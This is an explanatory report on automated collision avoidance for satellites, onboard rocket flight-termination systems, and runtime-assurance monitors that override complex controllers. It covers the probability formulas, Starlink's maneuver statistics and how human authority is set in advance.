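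Let d be the predicted miss distance and σ the uncertainty in relative position, equal in both directions across the line of approach. The probability density at distance d is exp(−d²/2σ²)/(2πσ²). Multiplying it by the area of a disk of radius R, which is πR², gives

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor is the chance of a collision when the predicted miss distance, d, is zero. The second reduces that chance as d grows. With a combined radius of 10 meters and an uncertainty of 100 meters, the first factor is 100/20,000, or 0.005. The collision probability is then 1 in 10,000 when d² = 20,000 × ln(50), which makes d about 280 meters.

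| Maneuver threshold | Used by | Predicted miss that triggers a maneuver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Most operators | 280 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | Starlink in 2021 | 353 m |
| 3 in 10 million | Starlink in 2026 | 441 m |

Starlink's current threshold is more than 300 times stricter than the usual one, but it should require only about 2.5 times as many maneuvers. The number of objects passing within a given distance grows roughly with the square of that distance, and the stricter threshold increases the distance by a factor of 441/280.

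The real trigger distance is probably larger. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) estimates from the number of maneuvers that Starlink satellites move at a predicted miss distance of about 665 to 788 meters. The formula gives those distances if the uncertainty is 160 to 190 meters instead of 100. SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance alone, which could explain part of the difference.

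Poor tracking can make a dangerous approach look safe. If the uncertainty is 1,000 meters, even a predicted direct hit has a calculated collision probability of only 1 in 20,000, so an operator using the 1 in 10,000 threshold would never move the satellite. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) calls this false confidence. At the same uncertainty, Starlink's stricter threshold would trigger a maneuver for any predicted miss below 3.2 kilometers, which offers some protection against bad data but causes many unnecessary maneuvers.

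Experts working with different data can also disagree. In April 2021, a European tracking service put the chance of a collision between a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket stage at one in five, while other analyses put it at one in fifty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Neither object could maneuver, but they missed each other.

### How ESA moved Aeolus

In the older practice, software handles most steps but a person makes the final decision. *Collision avoidance*, from the German space agency DLR, describes automated screening and even automated maneuver design, followed by a go/no-go decision that relies on analysts. These analysts are in the loop because the satellite stays on its path until they approve a maneuver.

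In the best-documented example, the European Space Agency moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus on Monday, 2 September 2019, to avoid a Starlink satellite. ESA (2019) gives the timeline. US military data first suggested a close approach about a week ahead. On the Wednesday before the maneuver, ESA contacted SpaceX, which replied within a day that it had no plan to act. On Thursday evening the collision probability passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. The team prepared a maneuver to raise Aeolus by 350 meters but kept monitoring the risk, and decided to go ahead only on Sunday, when the probability was about 1 in 1,000. The thrusters fired on Monday at 10:14, 10:17 and 10:18 UTC, about 45 minutes before the predicted closest approach at 11:02.

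The analysts had good reason to wait, because new tracking data usually reduces the uncertainty and many alarming conjunctions turn out to be harmless. Newman and Hejduk add that the collision probability alone is often a poor basis for action, because the geometry of the approach and the quality of the tracking also matter. A maneuver based on bad data can make a collision more likely.

The communication worked less well. *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*, in The Space Review, gives SpaceX's account. The company first declined to move its satellite because the probability of a collision was then 1 in 50,000. After the probability rose, a bug in the paging system kept the operator on duty from seeing the later messages. SpaceX was using automatic avoidance only in operational orbits, so it was switched off on this satellite, which the company had lowered to about 310 kilometers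 for a propulsion test. ESA could still plan safely because it knew from the earlier exchange that SpaceX's satellite would hold its course. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said no one was at fault but called negotiating by email "archaic".

### A maneuver every 76 seconds

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, according to SpaceX's (2026) 1 July filing with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses it in the US. That is an average of 1,138 a day, or about one every 76 seconds. Totals from SpaceX's earlier filings appear in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025).

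| Six months | Avoidance maneuvers |
|---|---|
| December 2022 to May 2023 | More than 25,000 |
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 |

The total number of avoidance maneuvers depends on how many satellites SpaceX flies, how much else flies near them and how cautious the company chooses to be. Over the last two periods, the total rose by 39%. SpaceX's averages per satellite imply that the fleet grew by about 19%, from roughly 8,200 satellites to 9,800, while the yearly rate per satellite rose from 36 to about 42. Fleet growth explains about half of the latest increase.

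A few objects account for part of the rest. Bela's *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink* reported that the Chinese satellite Honghu-2 caused 1,143 maneuvers in the second half of 2025. It caused 1,740 in the following six months. The ten objects that Starlink satellites avoided most often accounted for 13,541 maneuvers in the latest period, or 6.5% of the total.

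The threshold matters more over a longer period. The number of maneuvers roughly quadrupled between the second half of 2024 and the latest filing. Over about the same period, the fleet grew by a factor of about 1.7, from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026, according to Pultarova (2026), *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. Starlink's threshold was still 1 in 100,000 in June 2023, according to *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024), which also describes avoidance maneuvers setting off others within the fleet. Even if SpaceX tightened the threshold entirely after mid-2024, by the formula above the change accounts for a factor of only about 1.6. Fleet growth and the tighter threshold together account for a factor of 2.7, so something else must have raised the total by about half.

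More traffic is one possible reason for the rise in Starlink's avoidance maneuvers, because the number of working satellites outside Starlink grew from about 4,000 to 6,000. But maneuvers nearly tripled from one half-year to the next, around the start of 2025, too abruptly for growth in the fleet or the traffic to explain. SpaceX probably changed its rules around then, perhaps including its miss-distance criteria. The number of maneuvers therefore depends partly on SpaceX's caution and is not a count of near misses.

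In most of these cases a person would have had time to decide. In 2021 SpaceX told OneWeb, a rival constellation, that its own satellites maneuver about 12 hours before closest approach. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each maneuver, 1,138 a day would take about 190 hours, or 24 people working eight-hour shifts, which SpaceX could afford. If an analyst spent a full working day on each, which is closer to the care ESA took over Aeolus, SpaceX would need 1,138 analysts on duty every day.

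The ten-minute review would be feasible but nearly useless. At Starlink's threshold, about one conjunction in 3.3 million would end in a collision if no satellite moved. Reviewers would approve almost everything and never learn from the outcome whether they had been right, so the approvals would soon become a formality. Many more conjunctions never reach the threshold. In 2023 OneWeb was receiving about 53,000 conjunction messages a day and making six to eight maneuvers.

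An unnecessary maneuver does much less harm than an unnecessary disconnection from a well. It uses some propellant and slightly shortens the satellite's working life, whereas a collision can destroy both objects and scatter debris through a busy orbit. Because false alarms do so little harm, it makes sense for operators to set a cautious threshold in advance and let the satellite act on it. People could still check a sample of the maneuvers afterward.

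Phillip Cunio of George Mason University, interviewed by Durrett in *Autonomy On Orbit*, suggests having enough staff on duty for the moment when the most satellites need attention at short notice. That number could be high during a solar storm, which changes the drag on every satellite in low orbit at once and makes many predictions unreliable.

### Late maneuvers and faster tracking

Operators have less time to respond to a conjunction when another operator's satellite changes course without warning. In late 2025, according to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, a Starlink satellite was predicted to pass about 9,000 meters from another company's satellite. Five hours before the approach, the other satellite maneuvered, and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 meters. The other company had not shared its satellite's trajectory. With the same radius and uncertainty as before, the formula gives a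 collision probability of about 1 in 240.

Stargaze, SpaceX's tracking system, detected the change. It uses nearly 30,000 star trackers, which are cameras that Starlink satellites carry to work out which way they are pointing. These cameras also pick up passing objects, and the system produces new conjunction messages within minutes. The Starlink satellite planned a maneuver within an hour of the detection, bringing the risk back to practically zero.

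SpaceX adds that the response might have failed if it had required human approval. The example is stronger evidence for faster tracking than for removing people. An eight-hour screening cycle could have missed the event. A person on call could probably have approved one urgent maneuver within half an hour, leaving several hours for the thrusters to work. But the Aeolus paging failure is a reason not to rely on that person, and a few such events at once could overwhelm a small team.

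Faster processing of tracking data also gives human operators, as well as machines, more time to wait for better data before deciding. Nathan Benz, who manages NASA's tests of automated coordination, says in a NASA account that the team occasionally makes a maneuver it would have found unnecessary if it had been able to wait.

SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that SpaceX opened Stargaze, one of the faster tools, to other operators on 25 August 2026. The US government's traffic system can screen a trajectory on request in two to five minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*. But Stargaze does not track every object in the public catalogs, and it can detect maneuvers only after they have begun. SpaceX says operators' own plans remain the best source of information.

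### Who moves when both can

If two satellites both climb by the same amount to avoid each other, they may be no farther apart than before. Operators therefore need to agree which one moves and which one holds its course.

According to Hejduk and colleagues, NASA and SpaceX agreed in advance that SpaceX would make every avoidance maneuver between their two fleets. Under the agreement, NASA shares its planned maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and doesn't change them afterward. SpaceX also takes responsibility by default with other operators, but its staff can tell a Starlink satellite to stay put if the other operator prefers to move.

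In April 2021, OneWeb and SpaceX coordinated to avoid a possible collision between two of their satellites. Goldman (2021), SpaceX's director of satellite policy, wrote to the FCC that SpaceX had offered to move its satellite but wanted to wait for newer tracking data. OneWeb needed more time to prepare a maneuver, so it decided to move its own satellite and asked SpaceX to switch off automatic avoidance on the Starlink satellite. The next data put the risk below the threshold, but OneWeb's satellite moved anyway, and the two passed more than a kilometer apart. This is SpaceX's side of a dispute, and OneWeb had given the press a much more alarming account. Still, it shows why an operator that can respond later makes fewer unnecessary maneuvers.

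When another company's satellites climb or descend through Starlink's orbits, the operators usually divide responsibility for avoiding collisions by time. The passing satellite's operator is responsible while closest approach is still far off. Nearer the time, responsibility passes to SpaceX, whose satellites can respond later. If the first operator doesn't act, or only partly reduces the risk, the Starlink satellite can still move. SpaceX considers this arrangement more tolerant of faults, and neither side has to contact the other about every maneuver. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months to May 2026.

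Two automated fleets are harder to coordinate when both decide late. Each may plan a maneuver that the other cannot learn about until the next screening, which runs every eight hours. NASA's Starling mission, four small satellites that plan their own maneuvers, flew close enough to Starlink for the two teams to test a solution. A shared computer on the ground compares new trajectories in less than a minute and lists each risky conjunction with one of three labels.

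- "None" means that neither operator has taken responsibility.
- "Claimed" means that one operator will move, and the other should keep to its published path.
- "Refused" means that an operator will not or cannot move, for example because the satellite has no working thrusters.

The engineers first considered accepting only trajectories that caused no conflict with those already in the system. They dropped the idea because the next operator to update a trajectory would have to move, which would penalize sharing fresh data. They also thought operators from different countries were unlikely to obey one central authority. Under the voluntary system, each operator can see whether the other has accepted responsibility, and regulators can check the record later.

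NASA reports that in the test, Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the maneuver by itself. People monitored the experiment with kill switches and were to handle any serious conjunction manually. The result shows that the method works when two operators cooperate and the risk is low. It does not show what would happen between competitors, since an operator that can act later could always wait and let the other use its fuel. Hejduk and colleagues expect that licensing authorities will have to write guidance on this.

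### When data are missing or wrong

All these arrangements depend on each side knowing where the other is going. In its July filing, SpaceX listed 22 cases over six months in which a satellite did not reduce the collision risk as intended.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
| Outage of the website that distributes conjunction messages | 3 |
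| Missing or inaccurate trajectory from another operator | 2 |

That is about one failure for every 9,400 maneuvers. By SpaceX's own classification, in most cases the satellite received predictions that were too inconsistent or too late to act on. A human analyst with the same data would have had the same problem. SpaceX attributed none of the failures to a lack of time for the decision itself.

Newly launched satellites are hard to avoid because launch screening ends before the military has cataloged what the rocket released. The gap can last from a day to several weeks. In December 2025, a satellite from a Chinese Kinetica 1 rocket passed about 200 meters from a Starlink satellite. Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink engineering, said in *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* that, as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated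 the launch with satellites already in orbit. The launch company, CAS Space, pointed out that the satellites passed each other two days after liftoff, later than launch screening usually covers. SpaceX releases its own satellites at around 300 kilometers, where there are few others, and uploads their trajectories as soon as it can.

An operator that overstates the accuracy of its data can be as dangerous as one that shares nothing. Suppose two satellites are predicted to miss each other by 300 meters, with a true uncertainty of 100 meters. With a combined radius of 10 meters, the collision probability is about 1 in 18,000, and a Starlink satellite would move. If the reported uncertainty were 50 meters, the calculated probability would be about 3 in 10 billion, and the satellite would not move. According to SpaceX, OneWeb acknowledged in 2021 that its published uncertainties were too low.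 SpaceX responded by giving less weight to conjunction messages based on those figures, which required human judgment.

### Small risks repeated a million times

Hugh Lewis, who studies space sustainability at the University of Birmingham, thinks SpaceX manages its traffic very well but still expects a collision involving a working Starlink satellite. He told Pultarova that each avoidance maneuver leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, negligible by itself. But he expects the constellation to have made a million maneuvers by June 2027, and by 2030 it may make more than that every year. At that risk, a million maneuvers would result in one collision on average, with a 63% chance of at least one.

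Lewis's figure looks high for Starlink today, because Starlink's software keeps replanning until the risk is below 3 in 10 million. If every maneuver left exactly that risk, a million maneuvers would give a 26% chance of a collision, and many leave far less. But this calculation omits conjunctions that never reached the maneuver threshold, failed avoidance attempts and any errors in the tracking data. Lewis's general argument therefore holds, although the total risk is very uncertain.

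Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, adds that doubling the satellites in an orbital shell roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might meet. This applies less within Starlink, where SpaceX assigns satellites to slots that keep them apart, than between constellations that share an altitude without coordinating. Sgobba also says that unpredictable air drag makes collision probabilities so inaccurate that satellites often use fuel "dodging ghosts". He wants regulators to require companies to estimate their avoidance maneuvers before getting a license, while Lewis would keep constellations in separate orbits.

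SpaceX replies that the high count reflects its caution. It also retires satellites early if it expects them to become unreliable, and Euronews (2026) reports that it is lowering satellites to reduce the risk of collision. Failed satellites in low orbits soon fall back into the atmosphere. Nicolls attributes most of the risk in orbit to operators that do not coordinate, and SpaceX wants the FCC to make other companies publish the same figures. SpaceX's list of failures only partly supports Nicolls's claim. Inconsistent radar tracking accounts for 12 of the 22 cases, and launches and other operators' trajectories account for 7.

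As the number of satellites grows, safety in orbit also depends more on continued avoidance maneuvers. Calculations in *An Orbital House of Cards* suggest that if all satellites had stopped maneuvering in June 2025, a close approach that could end in a collision would have occurred after 5.5 days on average, compared with 164 days in January 2018. If the objects are assumed to be smaller, these times rise to 23 and 701 days. In either case, a constellation would not stay safe for long with automatic avoidance switched off. Operators would have a few days or weeks to restore the system, and they could not manually approve maneuvers at anything close to the present rate.

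### Light delay in geosynchronous orbit

The Space Review's June 2026 opinion piece *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* makes a more dramatic argument for automation. In its scenario, an American early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day, has only seconds to escape an approaching threat. It claims that a "massive light-time delay" makes human control physically impossible.

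The signal delay between the ground and a satellite is very short. A satellite in geostationary orbit, directly above the equator, is 35,786 kilometers up, so a signal traveling at the speed of light, 299,792 kilometers per second, takes about 0.12 seconds each way. The round trip takes about as long as a person needs to press a button when an expected light comes on. The delay is far shorter in low orbit.

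Contact, analysis and approval take much longer than the signal's round trip. If analysts need 20 minutes to understand an approach and their commanders need another 10 to approve a response, the round trip adds only about 0.01% to the total. A threat that arrived within seconds would leave too little time for this process even without the signal delay. But most objects sharing an orbit approach each other slowly. At 10 meters per second, one would take almost three hours to cover 100 kilometers.

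The article is more convincing about jamming. People must decide beforehand what a satellite may do by itself once it has lost its link, including whether a military satellite may do more than move away. Even without jamming, a satellite in low orbit passes out of a ground station's view within minutes and can lose contact unless other satellites relay its signal. A geostationary satellite stays above the same part of the Earth, so one well-placed station can keep it in view all day.

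## Destroying a stray rocket by onboard rules

For decades, a person on the ground decided whether to destroy a rocket that had left its course. The two main American launch ranges, in Florida and California, now require a computer on the rocket to make that decision. Flight termination means deliberately ending the flight of a rocket that endangers people, usually by destroying it. The computer follows fixed rules that people approve before launch, and it uses no machine learning.

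### The officer at the console

Until 2017, the command to destroy a rocket came from a range safety officer on the ground, according to DSIAC, an American military information center. Radars and signals from the rocket gave its position and velocity, which ground computers used to calculate the instantaneous impact point, where the rocket would fall if its engines stopped at that moment. The officer watched this point on a display marked with limit lines. If the point crossed a line, the officer sent a radio command that set off explosives on the rocket. In Air Force Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, Colonel Pat Youngson, the safety chief at Cape Canaveral, describes a roomful of people at consoles who "would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket".

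The officer monitored the flight (on the loop), but the rocket could be destroyed only on the officer's order (in the loop). In October 2014, for example, an Antares rocket carrying supplies for the International Space Station failed moments after leaving its pad in Virginia. The safety officer triggered the termination system before the rocket hit the ground, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Looks to Range of the Future 2028 Initiative* (2020).

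Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that safety officers had 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, not counting the time needed to send the command. That is slightly less than the average driver took to respond in the simulator experiments, although the officers were trained specialists watching for exactly this event. The article is about a company that makes onboard units, and the real figure varied. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), a guide to meeting the federal launch rules, describes the human delay as highly uncertain and usually the largest in the system. Officers typically take longer when the rocket looked normal until it failed. Some train to act before the rocket reaches the line, in which case their delay is negative.

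### From navigation sensors to explosives

The usual American onboard system works in five steps.

1. Engineers write a set of rules for the mission, and safety staff test and approve it before launch.
2. During the flight, satellite-navigation receivers and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, track the rocket. The termination system is separate from the computers that steer it.
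3. Two processors, each with its own sensor inputs, calculate where the rocket would fall and compare the result with the rules.
4. If the sensors disagree, the software decides which readings to use, for instance by a vote among them.
5. If valid data show that the rocket has broken a rule, the processor sends the destruct command. Either processor can do this alone.

The vote therefore applies to the data, not to the final command. If both processors had to agree, one dead processor would prevent the destruction of a dangerous rocket. If each processor independently failed to act in one of every 50 emergencies, both would fail in only one of every 2,500. But a false command from either one would destroy a healthy rocket. If both processors use the same rules, having two also gives no protection against a mistake in those rules.

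The onboard system is a form of runtime assurance, since it can override the computers that steer the rocket. Most of this work relies on the Core Autonomous Safety Software, which the US government owns. When NASA studied how to adapt onboard termination systems for rockets with crews, the only such system the Space Force had approved included this software.

### What the rules cover

The same types of rule work for a safety officer and for a computer, according to the FAA's guide.

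| Rule | The flight ends if |
|---|---|
| Impact line | the predicted impact point crosses a line on the map |
| Altitude limit | the rocket is too high or too low for the distance it has covered |
| Conditional limit, or "gate" | the rocket reaches a certain point, such as the approach to a continent, in poor condition |
| Equipment limit | vibration, heat or rotation threatens to disable the termination system |
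| Data-loss timer | all tracking data disappear and do not return before a countdown ends |

The last rule is the hardest to set, because a rocket that has lost its tracking data may still be flying normally. Analysts calculate how soon the rocket could reach a limit line if it turned as sharply as possible. If that would take 12 seconds and the system needs 1 second to act, the countdown to destruction can last at most 11 seconds. They also allow for ordinary gaps in the data. If a healthy rocket would be passing over people when the countdown ends, the system should wait until it would have passed them.

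Safety officers usually had another rule that let them destroy a rocket that was "obviously erratic". A computer cannot apply such a rule, and the FAA tells analysts not to rely on it even when an officer is present, because nobody can predict when the officer would act. The agency recommends measurable substitutes, such as a limit on how fast the rocket may rotate. But it also calls the old rule an important precaution against unforeseen failures, so an onboard system gives up some of that protection in exchange for speed and consistency.

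### Setting the limits

Analysts start from the number of people a launch might kill or seriously injure. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, a launch may cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the general public, or one for every 10,000 launches. The total comes from adding up the possible failures:

expected casualties = Σ (probability of the failure × average casualties if it happens)

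Suppose a guidance failure has a 2% chance of happening and would cause 0.05 casualties on average if the rocket flew on. The failure would contribute 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001, to the total, ten times the limit. If destroying the rocket in time lowers the average to 0.002 casualties, and the termination system works 999 times in 1,000, the overall average becomes 0.999 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.05, or about 0.002. The failure's contribution then falls to about 0.00004.

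The termination system's required reliability depends on the damage a failure would do, however unlikely that failure is. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average in areas the operator does not control, the system needs a design reliability of 99.9%, demonstrated at 95% confidence. A less demanding standard applies if the figure is between 0.001 and 0.01.

The limit must also leave room for delay, because the impact point keeps moving until the rocket breaks up or its engines stop. In the FAA's example, the last moment at which debris would still miss a populated area is 230 seconds after launch. A system that takes 2 seconds to act must therefore apply its limit at 228 seconds. The same reasoning gives the width of the flight corridor, the strip within which the impact point may wander without ending the flight. On each side of the planned path,

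corridor width = distance to the protected area − spread of the debris − sideways speed × delay

Suppose the protected area begins 20 kilometers from the planned path and debris can spread 5 kilometers. With a safety officer, the delay is 5 seconds: 2.5 to decide, 1.5 for tracking, radio and equipment, and 1 for uncertainty. With an onboard system, the delay is 1.3 seconds, including 0.3 for uncertainty. That 0.3 seconds is three times the standard deviation the FAA considers typical.

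| Sideways speed of the impact point | Corridor with an officer | Corridor with an onboard system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km/s | 10 km | 13.7 km |
| 2 km/s | 5 km | 12.4 km |
| 3 km/s | 0 km | 11.1 km |

The benefit grows later in the flight, when a small change in the rocket's velocity moves the impact point a long way. In the last row, the officer would have no room to wait and have to destroy a rocket that was exactly on course, while an onboard system could let it drift 11 kilometers and perhaps recover.

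This formula works only where the debris can fall without hitting anyone. Where a planned route crosses land, destroying the rocket may do more harm than letting it continue, and federal rules forbid limits that would increase the total risk to the public. The FAA's guide cites an Ariane 5 that flew in the wrong direction in January 2018. A rocket like that may be working normally, so the onboard rules should let it continue if the risk along its actual path is acceptable. A safety officer might have weighed that risk during the flight, but analysts preparing an onboard system have to examine many such wrong paths before launch.

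### From a light aircraft to a range requirement

NASA engineers tested an early version on the road in February 2005. That September they flew it near Kennedy Space Center in a privately owned single-engine plane (NASA, 2005). In April 2006 it flew on a small research rocket in New Mexico, unconnected to any explosives. The engineers gave one of its two processors three extra rules that a normal flight would break, so that it would issue destruct commands. A navigation receiver lost its signal at liftoff, the sort of fault a data-loss rule has to cover.

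The first operational use was on 19 February 2017, when a SpaceX Falcon 9 carried supplies to the International Space Station. It was the first launch with an onboard system on either of the Air Force's two ranges, according to the 45th Space Wing's *45th SW supports SpaceX’s CRS-10 launch*. The flight was more complicated than most because the first stage returned to land at Cape Canaveral minutes after liftoff.

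In November 2019 General John Raymond, then head of Air Force Space Command, signed a memorandum moving the ranges to onboard systems by the start of the 2026 fiscal year, Defense Daily (2020) reported. The document list in Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* gives the deadline as 1 October 2025 and lists the reasons as resilience, lower cost and greater capacity. This policy belongs to the military ranges, and the FAA's guide still accepts a safety officer, an automated system on the ground or a pilot.

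The Space Force wanted the change for practical reasons. A launch with a human safety officer used about 16 range systems, while a launch with an onboard safety system used about five, General Stephen Purdy told Air Force Magazine. Staff had to reconfigure the ground equipment for every launch, which limited how often rockets could fly. The Space Force also expected to free 13 people for other work. Reliability was also a concern, since salt air corroded the Florida equipment, animals chewed through wires and staff sometimes found radars out of order. But the ranges could not retire the equipment while any customer still needed it. 45th Space Wing's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* quotes an Air Force official saying that the full savings depended on every user switching, which helps explain why the ranges set a deadline.

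Some accounts mention slow human responses, but the Vandenberg list of reasons does not. *European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics* mentions reaction time, along with cost and launch rate. The officers had done the job for decades, and the growing number of launches seems to have been the strongest pressure to replace them.

### Starship in April 2023

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas on a test flight. The rocket left its planned path and the onboard system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay", according to the FAA's letter to SpaceX (2023). Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at nearly a minute, Fortune (2023) reports. Fortune describes the command as late, whereas the FAA's letter places the delay after the command. If the letter is right, the software issued the command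 but the rest of the system took far too long to carry it out.

In the example above, the onboard system had 1.3 seconds to act. If a rocket kept thrusting for another 50 seconds while its impact point moved sideways at 1 kilometer per second, that point would end up 50 kilometers past the limit line, well into the protected area. Replacing the safety officer had shortened the decision, but safety still depended on the slowest part of the equipment. An officer would probably have faced much the same delay, because a radio command would still have relied on explosives to break up the rocket.

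SpaceX investigated under FAA supervision and listed 63 corrective actions, including a stronger launch pad, changes to prevent leaks and fires, and more analysis and testing of the onboard safety system. SpaceNews reported that the company said it had made the system more reliable. The FAA's letter does not give the cause of the delay. The license had covered only one launch, so SpaceX had to show that it had carried out the corrective actions before it could fly again.

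Company announcements do not always make clear whether a person or a computer ended a flight. In March 2026 the Japanese company Space One lost its third Kairos rocket a few minutes after liftoff, and video showed it spinning out of control. The company said the flight was interrupted but did not identify the trigger in the statement quoted in Life.ru's *Запуск японской ракеты Kairos 3 пришлось аварийно прервать через несколько минут*.

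### What people still decide

People now exercise their authority mostly before launch and after landing, which makes this a clear case of advance authorization. They choose and test the limits. At Vandenberg, each new set of mission rules goes through validation with its own test cases. Federal rules also require an independent team to test safety-critical software and bar anyone from approving their own work.

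On launch day, a mission director gives the final approval. A safety official has direct access to the director and may examine every part of the operation. The company must specify in advance who can order a hold. Vandenberg still requires a console display for its range safety managers.

Some holds are also automatic. In July 2026, four of a Starship's 33 engines failed to ignite about a second before liftoff. The launch system shut down the other 29 and kept the rocket on the pad, according to KIRO 7's *SpaceX Starship launch aborted on the pad at the last moment*. A rocket still fixed to the pad is in a safe state. The launch team drained the fuel, and Musk said workers would replace two engines before the next attempt.

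If a rocket relies entirely on its onboard system, no safety officer can destroy it after liftoff or stop the system from destroying it. An operator may keep a ground command as well, but must then maintain the radio links and staff that the ranges wanted to eliminate. If the flight requires a highly reliable system, the ground equipment must also meet the same 99.9% standard.

People regain authority after the flight. The company must compare the flight data with its earlier assumptions and deal with any safety problem before the next flight of that vehicle. The limits therefore meet Baum and Laux's requirement that people be able to revise them.

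### Why few people objected

In Defense Daily's *Air Force Anticipates Resistance Toward Automated Launch Flight Safety System*, Colonel Janet Grondin says a few customers would be reluctant because they already had their own systems and budgets. Giving a computer the authority to destroy a rocket has caused far less dispute than autonomous weapons have.

One explanation is that safety officers already had little discretion. They mostly applied written limits, which engineers could convert into software. The decision is also narrow. The computer compares position, speed and equipment readings with set limits, and does not have to identify an enemy or judge anyone's intentions. A driller deciding whether to disconnect a rig has far more to consider.

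The consequences of a mistake are also easier to bound when nobody is on board. A false command destroys a rocket and its cargo, and analysts have already estimated where the debris would fall. A missed command is much worse, but analysts can include its probability in the casualty calculation. Engineers can also test the software against thousands of simulated failures without endangering anyone. Explosives are harder to test under realistic conditions, and in April 2023 the delay came after the software had sent the destruct command.

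### Rockets with people on board

Several of these advantages disappear when a rocket carries a crew. The federal casualty limits protect the public but not the people on board. An operator may also use flight termination to protect its crew, but the FAA's guide treats that use as outside the regulations. Onboard rules could therefore meet the casualty limits and still trigger the rocket's destruction before the crew had escaped.

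NASA lists the extra needs as delaying destruction so the crew can escape, providing other ways to abort, and considering whether people should be able to command or override the system. Each of these takes time. If the crew capsule needs 3 seconds to get clear, the onboard corridor in the first row of the earlier table shrinks from 13.7 kilometers to 10.7, barely wider than with a safety officer. In the last row it shrinks from 11.1 kilometers to 2.1. Shutting down the engines immediately would avoid much of this narrowing, because the impact point nearly stops moving once thrust ends. But the rocket might then fall in one piece with most of its propellant still aboard, so it would still need to break up before reaching the ground.

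A human override would be harder to justify on safety grounds. If the termination system includes a pilot's action, analysts must count the pilot's delay, which narrows the corridor again. A pilot who could block the destruct command might save the crew from a false alarm or keep a dangerous rocket flying toward a town, and would have little chance of telling which was happening in the second or two available. A delay fixed before launch gives the crew time to escape without depending on that judgment, but somebody must decide how much additional risk to the public is acceptable for the crew's sake.

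## Limits set in advance and the power to stop

The computer that destroys a stray rocket is a drastic form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, well-tested monitor overrides a complex controller just before the system crosses a safety limit. Most such monitors are designed to save the vehicle rather than destroy it. People approve the limit beforehand, so their control depends on how well they chose it and whether anyone can still stop the system when the limit turns out to be wrong.

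### A simple program watching a complex one

Engineers cannot test a complicated controller, least of all a learned one, in every situation it will encounter. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design called Simplex, which lets engineers use such a controller without proving it safe, as long as they can prove that the few simple parts around it are safe.

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action. Engineers may have written it by hand, or it may have learned from data.
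2. A monitor predicts the state the system would be in after that action.
3. A switching rule tests whether a trusted fallback could still keep the system safe from that state. If so, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the fallback takes over. It is a plain controller that does one thing, such as braking, and engineers have checked it thoroughly.
5. When the system is well inside its limits again, the first controller gets control back. The limit for returning is usually stricter than the limit for switching, or control would flip back and forth.

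Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the older 747.

Step 3 looks ahead, because by the time a system is visibly in danger the fallback may be useless. A car traveling at 20 meters per second (m/s) that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 meters to stop. At 41 meters from a wall, nothing has gone wrong yet. A tenth of a second later the car is 39 meters away, and full braking can no longer prevent the crash. In general,

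distance needed = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

If a vehicle moving at 20 meters per second needs 40 meters to brake, a machine that takes 0.1 seconds to respond adds 2 meters and has to start responding 42 meters from the wall, while a driver who takes 1.5 seconds adds 30 meters and has to start at 70.

The machine can therefore wait longer before intervening. Between 70 and 42 meters, which the car covers in 1.4 seconds, the driver may brake late, steer around the obstacle or see that it is moving out of the way. A safeguard that relied on the driver's response would have to raise an alarm at 70 meters in all these cases, most of them harmless. Waiting until 42 meters means fewer interruptions but leaves no margin for weaker braking. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Engineers therefore have to calculate the limit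 from the braking they can count on in bad conditions.

Many monitors correct the controller gradually instead of switching it off. They use a barrier condition, which limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. Let h be the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop, so that h is positive as long as the car can still stop. The monitor allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The less margin is left, the more slowly it has to shrink, so it never falls below zero.

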